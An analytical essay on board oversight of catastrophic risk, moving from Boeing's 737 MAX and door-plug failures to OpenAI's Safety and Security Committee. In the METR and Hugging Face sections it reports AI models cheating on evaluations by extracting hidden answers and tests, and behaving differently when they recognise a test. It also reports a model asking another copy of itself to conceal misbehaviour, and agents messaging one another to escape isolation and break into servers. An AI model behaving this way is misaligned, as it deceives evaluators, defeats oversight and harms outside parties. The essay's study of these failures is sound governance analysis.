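Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, alleging a breach of the duty of oversight. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) recounts their allegations, which drew on the board's own papers. According to the shareholders, no committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, the risks the audit committee dealt with were mostly financial, and the full board set aside no regular time for safety. They also alleged that the engineering groups that reviewed safety problems did not report to the directors. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* notes that the shareholders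 also accused the directors of focusing on rapid production instead of safety.

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. The board held an optional call about the crash almost four weeks later. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the directors decided to put off any investigation of their own until the official ones had finished.

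The court let most of the claims against the directors go ahead, and the case settled for $237.5 million without a trial. The court's account also relies on gaps in the documents. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) explains that the court inferred that if the papers Boeing produced contained no evidence in the directors' favour, there was none. This is reasonable so early in a case, but the directors may have discussed safety without anyone writing it down.

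BP's directors had watched the wrong measure of catastrophic risk, whereas Boeing's seem to have had no regular measure of it. Counting crashes, the most obvious measure, would not have helped. If a new airliner has made 200,000 flights without a fatal crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one in about 67,000 flights, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would be far worse than a normal modern airliner's.

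The directors needed to see the assumptions behind the design. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation of the software within a few seconds. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. A short list of single faults that could bring down the aircraft, with evidence that pilots could cope with each, would have drawn the board's attention to the software.

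After the first crash, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Boeing's directors could have asked their own engineers for such an estimate, and it would have been difficult to read it and still wait for somebody else to investigate.

### Boeing after it had a safety committee

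In August 2019 Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Its first chairman was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had been a director since 2009. Boeing also set up a central safety organisation with a reporting line to the committee, which closed the most obvious gap in the old arrangement.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 soon after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets and closed it without the bolts. They had made no official record of opening it, so no inspector knew to check it.

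In its final findings in 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. For about ten years, auditors and regulators had found problems in Boeing's process for recording removed parts, and Boeing's attempts to fix them had not worked. The NTSB also faulted the FAA for not making sure that Boeing fixed the process.

In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the MAX crashes published its report. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and procedures that changed so often that they confused staff. The panel began work before the door plug failed and did not investigate that accident.

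Neither inquiry established what managers had told the Aerospace Safety Committee about missing records, so it is impossible to tell whether the directors were uninformed, misled or inactive. Boeing may have set up its new reporting to prevent a repeat of the previous disaster, which began with a design decision, but the next one began with a repair on the factory floor. The committee may also have prevented other accidents.

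In 2024 Boeing agreed with the FAA to track six measures of factory work, including hours spent on repairs and the number of unfinished jobs that move down the line with an aircraft. These are sensible warning signs, but a count of recorded jobs would have missed the door plug, because nobody recorded its removal. To find unrecorded removals, Boeing would have had to inspect a random sample of finished aircraft and compare them with their records. Massey's directors needed the same kind of comparison, although the omissions at Upper Big Branch were deliberate.

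### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer can also reduce a frequent, minor problem while a rare, serious one gets worse, for instance if it mainly measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The four escapes in 50 attempts in the earlier example are more like a leak at a refinery than an injury to a worker, because they do no harm in themselves but show that a barrier has failed. A committee could ask for a report of every such failure and a list of the promised safety tests that the company has not yet finished.

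Directors of a frontier AI developer have one advantage over BP's board: the company releases only a few major models a year, so their committee can look at the results for each one instead of a company-wide average. BP's board oversaw hundreds of sites, and a report on all of them had to leave out most of the detail.

AI testing has no agreed standards like those for refinery equipment. A refinery's managers know how often to test a relief valve because manufacturers, engineers and regulators have agreed on an interval, and anyone can count the valves that are overdue. A board would learn much less from a similar count of AI tests.

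Older industries also have accident data. Drilling engineers know that kicks come before blowouts because they have studied many of both. AI developers have recorded some real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but they have no catastrophes to compare them with. An AI committee choosing a leading indicator is therefore partly guessing what the indicator predicts.

Regulators did not prevent any of these disasters. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board described the offshore regime as "unable to deliver the necessary oversight", and the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. But regulators left records that managers could not edit. A BP director who doubted the injury rates could have read the federal citations against Texas City, and a Massey director could have read the orders to clear the mine. AI developers are not routinely inspected, so their directors have far fewer outside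 records to check a reassuring report against.

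## Whether directors can judge an AI safety report

An AI developer's directors have few outside records to check a safety report against, so they have to find its weak points by reading the report itself. Most large companies have no director with a background in AI. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has two members who have done research on AI safety, but even they would find some recent test results hard to use, because the testers themselves did not trust the numbers.

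### How many boards have an AI expert

Only one of the main recent counts comes from a university. Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards*, for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched directors' published biographies for words about new technology. The other counts come from organisations that mostly sell data or advice and benefit if boards think they have a gap to fill. Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood counted for the data firm MSCI in *Enhancing AI Governance*. ISS-Corporate's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers the widest range of American companies. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) gives the consultancy EY's figures, and PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives those of the Conference Board, a business research group.

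| Count | Companies | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woerner (university) | 2,788 US-listed companies with revenue over $1 billion, 2024 | At least three directors whose biographies contain the chosen words | 26% of boards |
| Tufford and colleagues (data firm) | 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed countries, June 2025 | A director with directly relevant professional or academic experience | 25% of boards, 2% of directors |
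| ISS-Corporate (adviser) | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | A director with specialised AI skills, according to the company | 16% of boards |
| Henderson and Smith (consultancy) | S&P 500, 2026 | A director with AI experience, according to the company | 37% of boards, 5% of directors |
| PR Newswire (business group's figures) | S&P 500, 2025 | AI expertise that the company discloses | 2.7% of directors |

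EY's figure is the highest partly because the S&P 500 contains only very large companies, and partly because "experience" is a broader term than "expertise". The figure has risen quickly, from 11% in 2022.

Companies may overstate their directors' expertise. Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, examined cybersecurity, a skill that boards had rushed to add a few years earlier. In 2022, 149 S&P 500 companies listed cybersecurity in a table of directors' skills and credited 723 directors with it, but only 275 of those directors (38%) had biographies that described a cybersecurity expert. Of the 723, 570 had not been credited with the skill in 2019, and 348 of those were added only because their company had created a row for it. Companies usually let directors report their own skills, and one director said in an interview that, under outside pressure, "everybody's checking every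 box".

If companies were equally generous in crediting directors with AI expertise, EY's figure of 5% of directors would fall to about 2%. MSCI also found about 2%, in a different set of companies, by applying its own definition to directors' biographies.

Articles also still cite old figures. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cited a "recent" finding that 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI expertise. The figure appears in Nikitas's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, and it comes from filings dated September 2022 to September 2023, according to ISS-Corporate's *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024). The share was already 20% in the following year's count, reported in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI in Focus in 2025* (2025).

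About two-thirds of respondents in one survey said their board had limited or no knowledge of AI. Axios credited the survey to McKinsey, while Athena STEM Women's *The boardroom is writing a new job description* credited it to Deloitte and described a sample of about 700 directors and executives in 56 countries. In a separate survey by the software company Diligent, 8% of respondents rated their board strong on AI, the lowest score for any skill.

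New appointments are not changing this very fast. Of the directors who joined S&P 500 boards in the past year, 64% had experience as a chief executive or in finance, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026).

None of these counts measures whether a director could understand a safety report. Someone who ran a business that used machine learning to target advertisements might qualify under several of the definitions without ever having seen a test for dangerous capabilities.

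### Why good returns say little about safety

The MIT research has attracted attention because it links board expertise to financial performance. In 2024, companies with what Woerner called a digitally and AI-savvy board had an average return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies were 3.8 points below. The second figure follows from the first, since if 26% of companies average 10.9 points above their industry, the other 74% must average about 3.8 points below.

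The measure's history is a reason for caution. In 2019 the MIT group searched for 275 words and phrases, classed 24% of boards as savvy and found that their companies did about 30% better on several financial measures. When it used the same words again in 2024, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance had disappeared. The group then chose a new list with more words about AI, and the link came back. Updating the list was sensible because technology had changed, but replacing a measure after it stops predicting performance makes it more likely that the new one fits by luck.

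The savvy boards also belonged to much larger companies, with market values $15.5 billion above their industry's average. Rich, growing companies can attract directors who know about AI, so having such directors may be as much a result of success as a cause of it.

Even if AI-savvy directors raise profits, that would not make them good at safety. MIT defined savvy as an understanding of how new technologies will affect a business's success. A safety committee sometimes has to reduce that success. For example, a director who delayed a profitable release for three months would lower the return on equity.

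### One model, three very different results

On 26 June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about to become OpenAI's flagship model. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

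METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also slipped code into its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work.

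How testers score cheating can change a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time, so its horizon is above 20 hours. If the testers exclude the four cheating attempts, it succeeds on three of the remaining six, so its horizon is exactly 20 hours.

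METR tried all three methods on its real data.

| Cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are a fair sample |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Beating the test takes the same ability as doing the task |

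METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The last is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the runs that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

A briefing paper could accurately tell directors that outside testers had put the horizon at 11.3 hours, since METR's standard method gives that result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and below Claude Mythos. The directors would conclude that Sol was nothing new. If the paper gave only the 270-hour figure, they would think Sol was extraordinary. They would not learn from either figure that the test had failed to measure the model, or that the model had cheated.

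A competent director would ask for the range around any single figure, and then ask why the range was so wide. After hearing about the cheating, the director could ask which tasks it affected and whether anyone had repaired them and run them again. If Sol solved the repaired tasks honestly, the higher estimates would become more plausible, and if it failed them, 11.3 hours would look more accurate. The director should also ask whether the safeguards would be good enough at 70 hours as well as at 11. If they would, the committee can accept the uncertainty, but otherwise it needs a better test before it approves the release.

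Cheating by digging hidden code out of a test is similar to what the model in the earlier example did when it got out of a sealed network in 4 of 50 attempts. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A safety committee should hear about such behaviour whatever the model's time horizon is.

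Finally, the director should ask what METR's reassurance was based on. METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, but it drew on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to review and approve the text before publication. METR said that this review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It would therefore be fair to tell the board that an independent evaluator agreed with the company only if these qualifications were included.

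### Weak tests, wary models and careful wording

A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but when the model fails, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, a problem specialists call under-elicitation. Results depend on the instructions, the tools the model can use, the time it has, the number of attempts and whether its safeguards are switched on. A model that refuses to write malicious software will score badly on a hacking test even if it is very good at hacking, and an attacker who gets around the refusal could use that ability. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol as well as the final one, presumably so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

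Directors don't need much technical knowledge to check whether a test understated a model's abilities. They can ask whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. If better instructions and tools raised it from 10% to 20% in the second week and to 35% in the third, then 35% is a minimum, and users will have months to improve on it.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This matters most for tests of behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see it misbehave 1% of the time. The briefing paper will then report a tenth of the real rate.

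METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. It said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model could have learned to hide it. A committee that likes to see bad numbers fall, as BP's directors did with injury rates, could mistake such a change for improvement. METR thought that testing a model before release could not settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

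A director can still usefully ask whether the model behaves differently in the company's own daily work, where it has fewer cues that it is being tested. A director can also ask whether the developer has trained the model to make its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, look better. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training because it would give the model an incentive to conceal its intentions.

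The wording of a finding can mislead as well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level, though it had not established this. The policy is cautious, but "cannot rule out" can describe very different amounts of evidence. If a model fails a dangerous task in all of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the limit is about 1%. A developer could use the same phrase in both cases, and a director who sees it in every report will probably stop noticing it. A director can ask what result would have allowed the company to rule the danger out, and whether anyone ran that test.

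OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI is "treating" Sol and two smaller models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. A director cannot tell from that word alone whether the models were shown to reach that level or OpenAI was being careful. By contrast, the card states outright that none of the three reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

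In its published summary, METR gives an opinion only on the Critical threshold, which is a level above High, so it does not confirm this last finding. Sol could be below Critical and still have reached High. A slide that put the two statements side by side would contain no errors, but a director would have to know the order of the levels to see that METR's statement did not confirm the other.

### Who has the background

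Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, is well qualified to ask about test methods. He developed some of the first ways to build deep learning models whose answers provably do not change when an input changes slightly. In 2023 his team found an automatic way to get past the safeguards of large language models. When he joined the board in August 2024, OpenAI's announcement and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* both listed him as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. Neither announcement mentions a recusal. AI developers are likely customers for Gray Swan, so if he still advises it, the committee should know what business Gray Swan does with OpenAI.

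Paul Christiano's research contributed to the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He also has unusually many ties to the industry. He worked at OpenAI and served as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he joined the government in 2024, and METR began as a team at his Alignment Research Center. Christiano thinks AI research could be fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years, so he has good reason to press OpenAI on its self-improvement tests.

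The recusal that the OpenAI Foundation announced applies only to his government job, so he can freely judge OpenAI's evaluations on the Safety and Security Committee. The government loses an expert evaluator, and the committee presumably gets no inside knowledge of the government's tests of other companies' models.

The other three members have different backgrounds. Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency, and that experience should help with cyber risks. Adam D'Angelo was Facebook's chief technology officer, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer.

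Few outside directors at other frontier developers have a comparable background in AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a leading AI researcher, but the board has to oversee him. Anthropic has appointed outside directors including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. John Hennessy, who became Alphabet's chairman in 2018, is an eminent computer scientist, but he is known for his work on processor design.

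It is hard to tell whether Meta's directors can judge an AI safety report. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that Meta's 2025 filing to shareholders gave oversight of AI development to the board's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, though Meta's safety framework does not mention such a role for directors. The filing did not list directors' skills or describe any training for them, whereas the defence company Lockheed Martin identified its directors with AI expertise.

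### The argument over specialist directors

The case for specialists is that directors need expertise as well as independence. Shapira and Nili argue that even a highly motivated director without relevant experience may struggle to ask the right questions, follow the answers or anticipate problems. Studies of accounting are consistent with this, finding that companies with financial experts on the board tended to have fewer restatements. Shareholders have also pressed for specialists. When Boeing settled their lawsuit over the 737 MAX, it agreed to appoint a director with expertise in aircraft safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

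The main argument against appointing specialists is that the other directors may stop thinking for themselves. Shapira and Nili describe an authority bias, a tendency to give too much weight to the views of people who seem to know more. Directors they interviewed raised this without prompting, usually about cybersecurity. Once a board had an expert, the other directors had less reason to learn about the subject and felt less able to challenge what they heard. Enron's financially expert directors may have had this effect on the rest of its board.

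Adding a specialist to a committee can make it less likely to catch a flaw in a safety report if the other members stop reading carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee has five members without special knowledge, each with a 20% chance of noticing the flaw. If they read the report independently, the chance that at least one notices is 67%. If a specialist with a 60% chance replaces one of them and the other four read as carefully as before, the committee's chance rises to 84%. If the other four leave the reading to the specialist, the chance is only 60%.

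Shapira and Nili doubt that directors who are going to defer to somebody should prefer a fellow director to a manager, because they may trust a colleague even more and so become less critical. The argument for deferring to a director seems stronger for an AI safety committee than for an ordinary board. The managers who present the results often want to release the model, and even excessive trust in an independent specialist is probably safer than excessive trust in those managers.

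Having several specialists may help. A board chair told the MIT researchers that one digitally savvy director had changed little and that two "talked mostly to each other", but that with three the subject became part of every discussion. This is one chair's recollection, and it concerns digital business. Two of the SSC's five members are AI safety specialists, so it may have to guard against those two talking mostly to each other. A lone expert is more typical at ordinary companies. ISS-Corporate found only 128 companies in the five leading industries with two or more AI-skilled directors.

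Experts also need a position that lets them use their knowledge. Tufford and colleagues count a director as an "integrated" expert only if the director is independent, serves on fewer than four boards, has a committee seat or other meaningful role, and either owns at least $150,000 of the company's shares or is subject to a share-ownership policy. Only 14% of boards had such a director in mid-2025, and the most common reason for failing was the lack of a meaningful role. The shareholding test suits investors but is questionable for a safety committee, because it would exclude a specialist who owned no shares and was not subject to such a policy, even though that specialist would have less to lose from stopping a release.

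Industry ties are harder to avoid, because people learn to evaluate frontier models mostly by working for the developers, for the organisations that test their models, or for governments that hire from both. Excluding everyone with such a history would rule out nearly everyone who could spot a test that failed to draw out a model's full capabilities. It is more practical for members to disclose their ties and recuse themselves from particular decisions, and Christiano's government role shows that a recusal can be quite broad.

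The SEC has considered a similar question, whether boards need a cybersecurity expert. In March 2022 it proposed that listed companies disclose whether any director had expertise in the subject, but it dropped this requirement from the final rules it adopted in July 2023. It accepted that directors with broad risk-management skills can often oversee cybersecurity without being experts, as they do with other technical subjects. The rules instead require companies to describe how the board oversees cyber risks and what expertise the responsible managers have.

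That reasoning partly carries over to AI. A retired banker can ask why a result has no uncertainty range, or who could have edited an evaluator's conclusions. But an ordinary board mostly supervises a cybersecurity programme that managers run, while the SSC may have to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. If managers answer that they repaired the faulty tasks and the model still scored 11 hours, someone on the committee has to be able to judge the repair.

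## OpenAI's board and safety committee in practice, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, OpenAI's small nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. The independent Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which dates from September 2024, has the narrower power to delay a release, and its chair has testified that it has formally requested a delay twice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers after staff had missed or misjudged warning signs for about two months. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about those signs at the time.

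The best evidence is sworn testimony from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against Altman and OpenAI. OpenAI's reports are detailed, but in them the company is explaining its own failure. Journalists have seen some internal messages, though many of their sources are anonymous. Former directors and dismissed employees have made allegations that OpenAI disputes.

### What the 2023 directors say they were not told

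Helen Toner, one of three outside directors in 2023, gave her unsworn account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She alleged that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022, and that directors learned about it on Twitter.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had been a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That explains why managers might not have thought it needed a board paper, and few people expected it to become so popular. But it also suggests that OpenAI had no firm rule about which launches managers had to report to the board, just as Blue Bell had none for food safety.

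Toner also alleged that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* journalist, reported an example in *The Optimist* (2025). According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

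Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its release without the joint safety board's approval. The outside directors learned of this only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting.

Toner's last main complaint concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies and which Altman legally owned. She alleged that he had not told the board he owned it, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund, and he gave up control of it in 2024. Even if he never stood to gain, the directors could not judge his independence properly without knowing about his ownership.

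Some of the board's information came from senior managers. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of the claims he took from her. His testimony is good evidence of what the directors read, but weaker evidence that all of it was true.

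### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023 Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined.

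The directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not sustain the decision once most of the staff were ready to leave with him. They probably made this worse by not explaining their reasons, because employees could not judge whether the dismissal was justified. Delaying a release by a few weeks is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and employees are unlikely to resign over it. D'Angelo, who voted for the dismissal, now sits on the committee that can ask for such a delay.

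The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the old board's removal of Altman, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also noted that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

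WilmerHale's conclusion and Toner's account could both be largely true, although they seem to conflict. Directors who think a chief executive gives them false information about safety reviews may dismiss him because they can no longer rely on him, even if they don't believe any particular product is unsafe.

Each side also had reasons for its emphasis. Toner was defending a decision that had cost her a board seat. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced the findings. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale looked into the three GPT-4 approvals or, if it did, what it found.

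### Two formal requests for a delay

Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose, went to trial in federal court in California in the spring of 2026. The trial did not change who controls OpenAI. In September the Foundation still appointed the PBC's directors, and Altman was still chief executive. But lawyers questioned the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, under oath, and his answers are the most specific public evidence of what the committee has done.

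Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition's latest review of OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, quotes the transcript of 12 May. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed models, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

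These delays became public only through a lawsuit about something else. They are evidence that the SSC does more than approve what managers submit. Not For Private Gain, which is often critical of OpenAI, rated the company as complying with its commitment that the committee can require safeguards or halt releases.

The testimony does not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so the public cannot tell how strict the committee is. A formal request could be a week of extra tests on a minor model or a two-month hold on a flagship. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Kolter had some interest in making his committee look effective, though he also had a strong reason not to lie under oath.

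The informal delays may be the better sign. A committee that will not finish its review until it has the missing data is treating a gap in the evidence as a reason for suspicion, as it should under Grossman's and Milgrom's models. But it can only do this for gaps it knows about.

Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC, also testified. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the question was about research, not oversight. Still, Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, so the SSC must have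 had little or no help from full-time Foundation staff for most of its existence.

### The Hugging Face incident, May to July 2026

On the day of Kolter's testimony, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, were supposed to work in isolation, but more of them found the notes and began to leave their own. Over the next two months, exchanging notes helped them get onto the internet and, in July, break into Hugging Face.

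OpenAI published two unsworn accounts of the incident on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a summary for general readers, and a longer technical report describes more of what OpenAI's staff saw. The table combines the two.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posted the first message to other agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
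| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet without permission | Around this time an internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it; the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance |
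| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after partial repairs | Staff who approved the restart |
| 8 July | Agents got back online and built a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer | Staff who did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
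| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to link its agents to the intrusion | Security staff, then executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its role public | Everyone |

About 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the outside investigation that Not For Private Gain cites. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private material. OpenAI said the attack had not affected its own customers' data. The agents were trying to find answers to the test, and OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

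By 27 June the responders knew that agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders handling the crash on 5 July did not. They repaired the weaknesses they could see, which incidentally wiped the message board, and the tests started again two days later. The warning was therefore lost several levels below the SSC, apparently without anyone hiding it.

OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in its technical report it wrote that they "could have". Metz and Stone reported the weaker wording in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. "Should have" seems fairer, because a team had seen agents get around two restrictions almost seven weeks before the break-in.

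Other evidence suggests that the company's timeline may be incomplete. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed its systems as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed that day's event. But other researchers who saw his evidence thought the probing went further than OpenAI had described, though they found no sign that it led to a breach. Reuters also noted that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

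Executives may also have had a more general warning. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The newspaper saw messages, and the employees said executives had told them the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. In his published reply, an OpenAI spokesman did not deny the exchange and said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

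The employees were right about monitoring. OpenAI had a system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because the company has improved its monitoring knowing exactly what these agents did.

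### When the safety committee heard

The earliest public sign of the SSC's involvement is OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, which stated that the company was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effects (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack only the day before, so "regularly" must have described either a plan or briefings that had begun earlier on a related problem. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

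OpenAI has disclosed little more than that. Its August summary does not mention the SSC. The technical report ends by stating that the investigation and repairs went through the company's usual safety governance. It then describes the committee's role but gives no date on which anyone informed the committee. The report does state that response teams reported regularly to executives.

The directors probably did not know about the message board before the attack. If the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July were unaware of it, a part-time committee above them is unlikely to have heard. If so, the directors never received a report, whereas the Clovis board allegedly had the right numbers and ignored them. This is only an inference, since someone could have told the committee in June about unexpected internet access, or in early July about the crash, and made it sound like an ordinary security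 fault.

The committee's routine may have made it less likely to ask about the model behind most of the attack. Kolter says the committee asks its questions before a final review of a model. This model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no release review at which the directors would naturally have asked about it. A committee can catch this kind of problem only if managers must report failures during training and testing as they happen.

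OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which events staff must escalate, who must respond and who can stop or restart a test. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. These rules directly address the mistake of 27 June, but the published outline has no rule on when the SSC must hear about an incident. OpenAI could require staff to tell the committee's chair within a day whenever a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it.

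### Astra and the pauses

The SSC had another important decision to make that summer when OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that it was treating Astra as Critical, and began releasing it a few days later.

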